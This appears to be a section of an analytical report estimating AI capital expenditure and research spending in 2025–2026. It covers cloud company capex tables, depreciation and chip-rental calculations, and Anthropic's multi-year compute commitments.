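### What the largest cloud companies spend

The 2025 figures below come from the companies' own results. The 2026 figures are the companies' October forecasts, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

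| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **412** | **720–740** |

In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) gives a similar total for 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level. The $828 billion figure uses the top of each company's forecast and includes as much as $88 billion for SpaceX.

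Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion between July and September 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and deliveries. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers for websites and databases.

The most specific estimate of the AI share is 75%, in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), an article from an engineers' association. Its numbers probably came from CreditSights, a credit-research firm that published the same ones. CreditSights forecast that the four companies above and Oracle would spend $600 billion in 2026, including $450 billion on AI.

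The four companies alone have already passed that total, so the AI share is probably higher now. If their non-AI spending is no more than the $150 billion forecast for all five companies, AI accounts for at least 79% of their 2026 total. An AI share of 75% in both years gives about $310 billion of AI investment in 2025 and $540 billion to $555 billion in 2026.

These four companies are not the only buyers. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Some data centres belong to investors who rent them to technology companies. Meta is paying for only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

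### Why investment and research expense cannot be added

Adding the four companies' $412 billion to the $143 billion of research spending would give $555 billion for 2025. That sum counts many chips twice, because the rent developers pay to use the chips repays the companies that bought them.

Anthropic, for example, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense was almost 19 times as much, because other companies own nearly all the equipment it uses. One of them is SpaceX, which agreed to rent computing to Anthropic until May 2029, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's expense therefore includes rent for chips that are also counted in SpaceX's capital expenditure.

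Companies may also buy chips in one year and use them in others. A company that buys a chip in December 2025 records the whole price as capital expenditure for that year, though researchers may not use the chip until the following spring and can then use it for years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of this year's investment pays for future capacity, such as power contracts, and adds no usable computing yet.

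### What a data centre costs per year

A purchase has to become a yearly cost before it can be compared with a research budget. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The simplest method spreads the building cost over five years:

$38 billion ÷ 5 + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion a year

Most of the running cost is electricity. At the prices and usage that Epoch AI assumes, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 7%. The total depends far more on how long the equipment is assumed to last.

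Servers wear out at a different rate from buildings, so their costs should be spread over different periods. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings and power equipment costs 13 cents. At those rates, $38 billion of investment costs $7.6 billion a year only if about $24 billion of it goes to servers and networking and $14 billion to everything else. Alphabet reports almost the same split, with 65% of its recent technical investment in servers and networking and 35% in data centres. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein put mechanical and electrical systems alone at close to a third of the cost.

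| Life of servers and networking | Life of buildings and power equipment | Yearly cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15 years | 9.8 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 8.5 |
| 5 years | 15 years | 6.6 |
| 6 years | 15 years | 5.8 |
| 7 years | 20 years | 5.0 |

The simple method overstates depreciation because buildings last longer than five years. Epoch AI's full model uses longer lives for buildings but adds the return that investors expect, and these differences happen to cancel out, so it also gives $8.5 billion. With that return included, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

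Alphabet's accounts spread the cost of servers over six years. Critics of the technology companies argue that AI chips become obsolete sooner, which would make reported costs too low. Rental prices are some evidence against this. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% this year, which would be odd if older chips were quickly losing their value. But a shortage could be holding prices up, and one year of rising prices doesn't show how much a chip will rent for in its sixth year.

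By the same arithmetic, capital expenditure can far exceed yearly cost. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies' investment is growing at a fairly steady 70% a year. If everything they buy lasts five years and arrives evenly through the year, each year's depreciation is only about 36% of that year's purchases, because most of the equipment in use dates from earlier years, when they bought less. On that basis, $310 billion of AI investment in 2025 corresponds to about $110 billion of depreciation.

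### Pricing the world's chips

The second method ignores purchases and asks what it would cost to rent every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At $2 an hour for all 8,760 hours of a year, they are worth:

20 million × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $350 billion

If frontier developers use 45% of that computing and devote 55% of their share to research, their research compute is worth about $87 billion. Each row below changes only one assumption.

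| Assumption changed | Research compute, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| 16 million chips running, instead of 20 million sold | 69 |
| 12 million chips running | 52 |
| $1.50 an hour | 65 |
| $3 an hour | 130 |
| Frontier developers use 35% | 67 |
| Frontier developers use 50% | 96 |
| Research takes 50% | 79 |
| Research takes 75% | 118 |
| Average number of chips during 2025 | 53 |

The last row corrects a plain error in the starting estimate. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so a count from December greatly overstates what developers could use in the spring. With steady growth, the average over a year is:

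(end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start) = (20 − 6.7) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 12.1 million

That average is 61% of the December figure. Slower growth makes the correction only slightly smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6 times for a more recent year, which would make the average 64% of the December figure.

The 45% share is another weak point. Applying it to 20 million chips gives frontier developers 9 million, but Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest American developers add up to only 6.1 million. Epoch's figure covers running chips, whereas the 20 million includes chips awaiting installation. Starting from the 6.1 million avoids guessing a share. If the five developers' combined stock also tripled during the year, they had an average of 3.7 million chips. Renting those at $2 an hour would cost $65 billion, including $36 billion for research.

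The price of $2 an hour is about right for developers that rent. OpenAI's computing grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, which averages about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion then works out at $2.07 per H100-equivalent hour. Using the December count instead of the average would give only $1.07.

Companies that own their chips pay less for compute than those that rent them. A one-gigawatt data centre can power enough of Nvidia's GB200 chips to match roughly 1.2 million H100s. If it costs $8.5 billion a year, each H100-equivalent costs about 80 cents an hour. Older chips cost more for the same work. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI pay an average of $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay $2, the estimated cost of the five developers' research compute falls from $36 billion to about $27 billion.

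### From computing to total research spending

Spending on research compute leaves out researchers' pay, data and other costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $25 billion on research in 2025, according to the estimates used earlier. Their research compute cost $12 billion to $15 billion, depending on whether the figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's estimate or Microsoft's charges. Their total research spending was therefore 1.7 to 2 times their spending on research compute. The ratio was closer to 1.3 at MiniMax and Z.ai, which don't give staff share awards on the scale of OpenAI's.

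Multiplying $27 billion by 1.3 gives $35 billion, and multiplying $36 billion by 2 gives $72 billion. The five American developers' budgets total about $49 billion, which is well within that range.

The two methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The earlier budgets for Meta and xAI came from the same chip counts, and only OpenAI's came directly from accounts. The agreement still makes it unlikely that the total missed half of the five developers' spending, because they would have needed many more chips or much more expensive ones.

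Adding staff and other costs to the uncorrected $87 billion, at OpenAI and Anthropic's ratios, would put frontier developers' research spending at around $150 billion to $175 billion, more than the central estimate for all AI research in the world.

Chip counts also provide a check on the wider total, though a less precise one. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, the average for the year was about 9.7 million, worth $170 billion at $2 per chip per hour. Subtracting the five developers' $65 billion leaves $105 billion for everyone else. The middle total includes $89 billion of research outside the frontier developers. If half of that paid for computing, the research used about 42% of everyone else's chips. This is possible but seems high, given how many of those chips are used to recommend videos or handle cloud customers' requests.

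The high estimate for the middle total, $251 billion, looks much less plausible. It includes $176 billion of research spending outside the frontier developers. If half of that went on computing, research would take up 84% of everyone else's chips. The estimate could still be right if most of the money went on staff, as it may at banks and universities.

### Commitments over many years

The largest numbers in news about AI are usually promises to pay for future computing. Anthropic's draft prospectus put its infrastructure plans at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, so the plans were about 58 times as large as six months of actual expense.

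| Partner | Commitment, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 |
| Amazon | 110.0 |
| xAI | up to 84.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 |
| AMD | over 20 |

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic could leave most of the xAI agreements with 90 days' notice, so it may never pay the full $84.5 billion. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. That matches the share that Anthropic said it could not cancel or would have to pay for even if it didn't use the computing.

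The total has also changed quickly. The version of the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October gave $542 billion to $567 billion, as Forlini reported. A week later an amendment gave $895.4 billion. By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's commitments grew by almost three-quarters between the September report and November, but that growth reflects signed contracts rather than model training.

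The payment schedule is more useful than the total.

| Period | Amount, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The figure in the first row is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualised spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that costs will keep rising fast. Much of the computing it covers will serve customers, so it isn't an estimate of capabilities spending. The average after 2030 is low because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that far ahead, not because it expects to shrink.

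Commitments along a supply chain also overlap. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Some of that will pay for the chips and electricity that Google has promised to Anthropic, so adding Alphabet's commitments to Anthropic's would count some spending twice.

### Capital expenditure as a measure and as a ceiling

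Capital expenditure is the right measure for the broad definition of capabilities spending, which counts investment in the equipment that makes AI progress possible. The five companies, including Oracle, made about $330 billion of capital investment in AI in 2025. Adding roughly $70 billion for the half of the world's AI research budget that doesn't pay for computing gives $400 billion. The broad total must be higher, because this leaves out SpaceX, Chinese companies and smaller cloud providers.

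Capital expenditure gives only an upper limit on spending under the narrow and middle definitions. The four largest companies' AI investment in 2025 was $310 billion, a little over twice the central estimate for all AI research, whereas Gartner's figure for AI spending is 12 times that estimate. Capital expenditure also includes investment that sales don't pay for. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

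But research spending can exceed capital expenditure. If companies stopped buying chips for a year, investment would fall close to zero while researchers carried on with the chips they had. Research spending is lower now because investment is growing so fast, but that could change in the first year of a slump.

The rental value of the existing chips is a sounder limit, because researchers can't use more computing than the world has. At $2 an hour, renting the average stock of all chips sold would have cost about $210 billion in 2025. Research compute must have cost less than that unless the typical price was well above $2. Doubling the figure to allow for staff and other costs gives a ceiling of about $425 billion for all AI research. The doubling is a rule of thumb from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a university department may spend far more on people than on chips. Even so, the ceiling is about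 a quarter of Gartner's total, and it would remain a sensible limit if investment collapsed.
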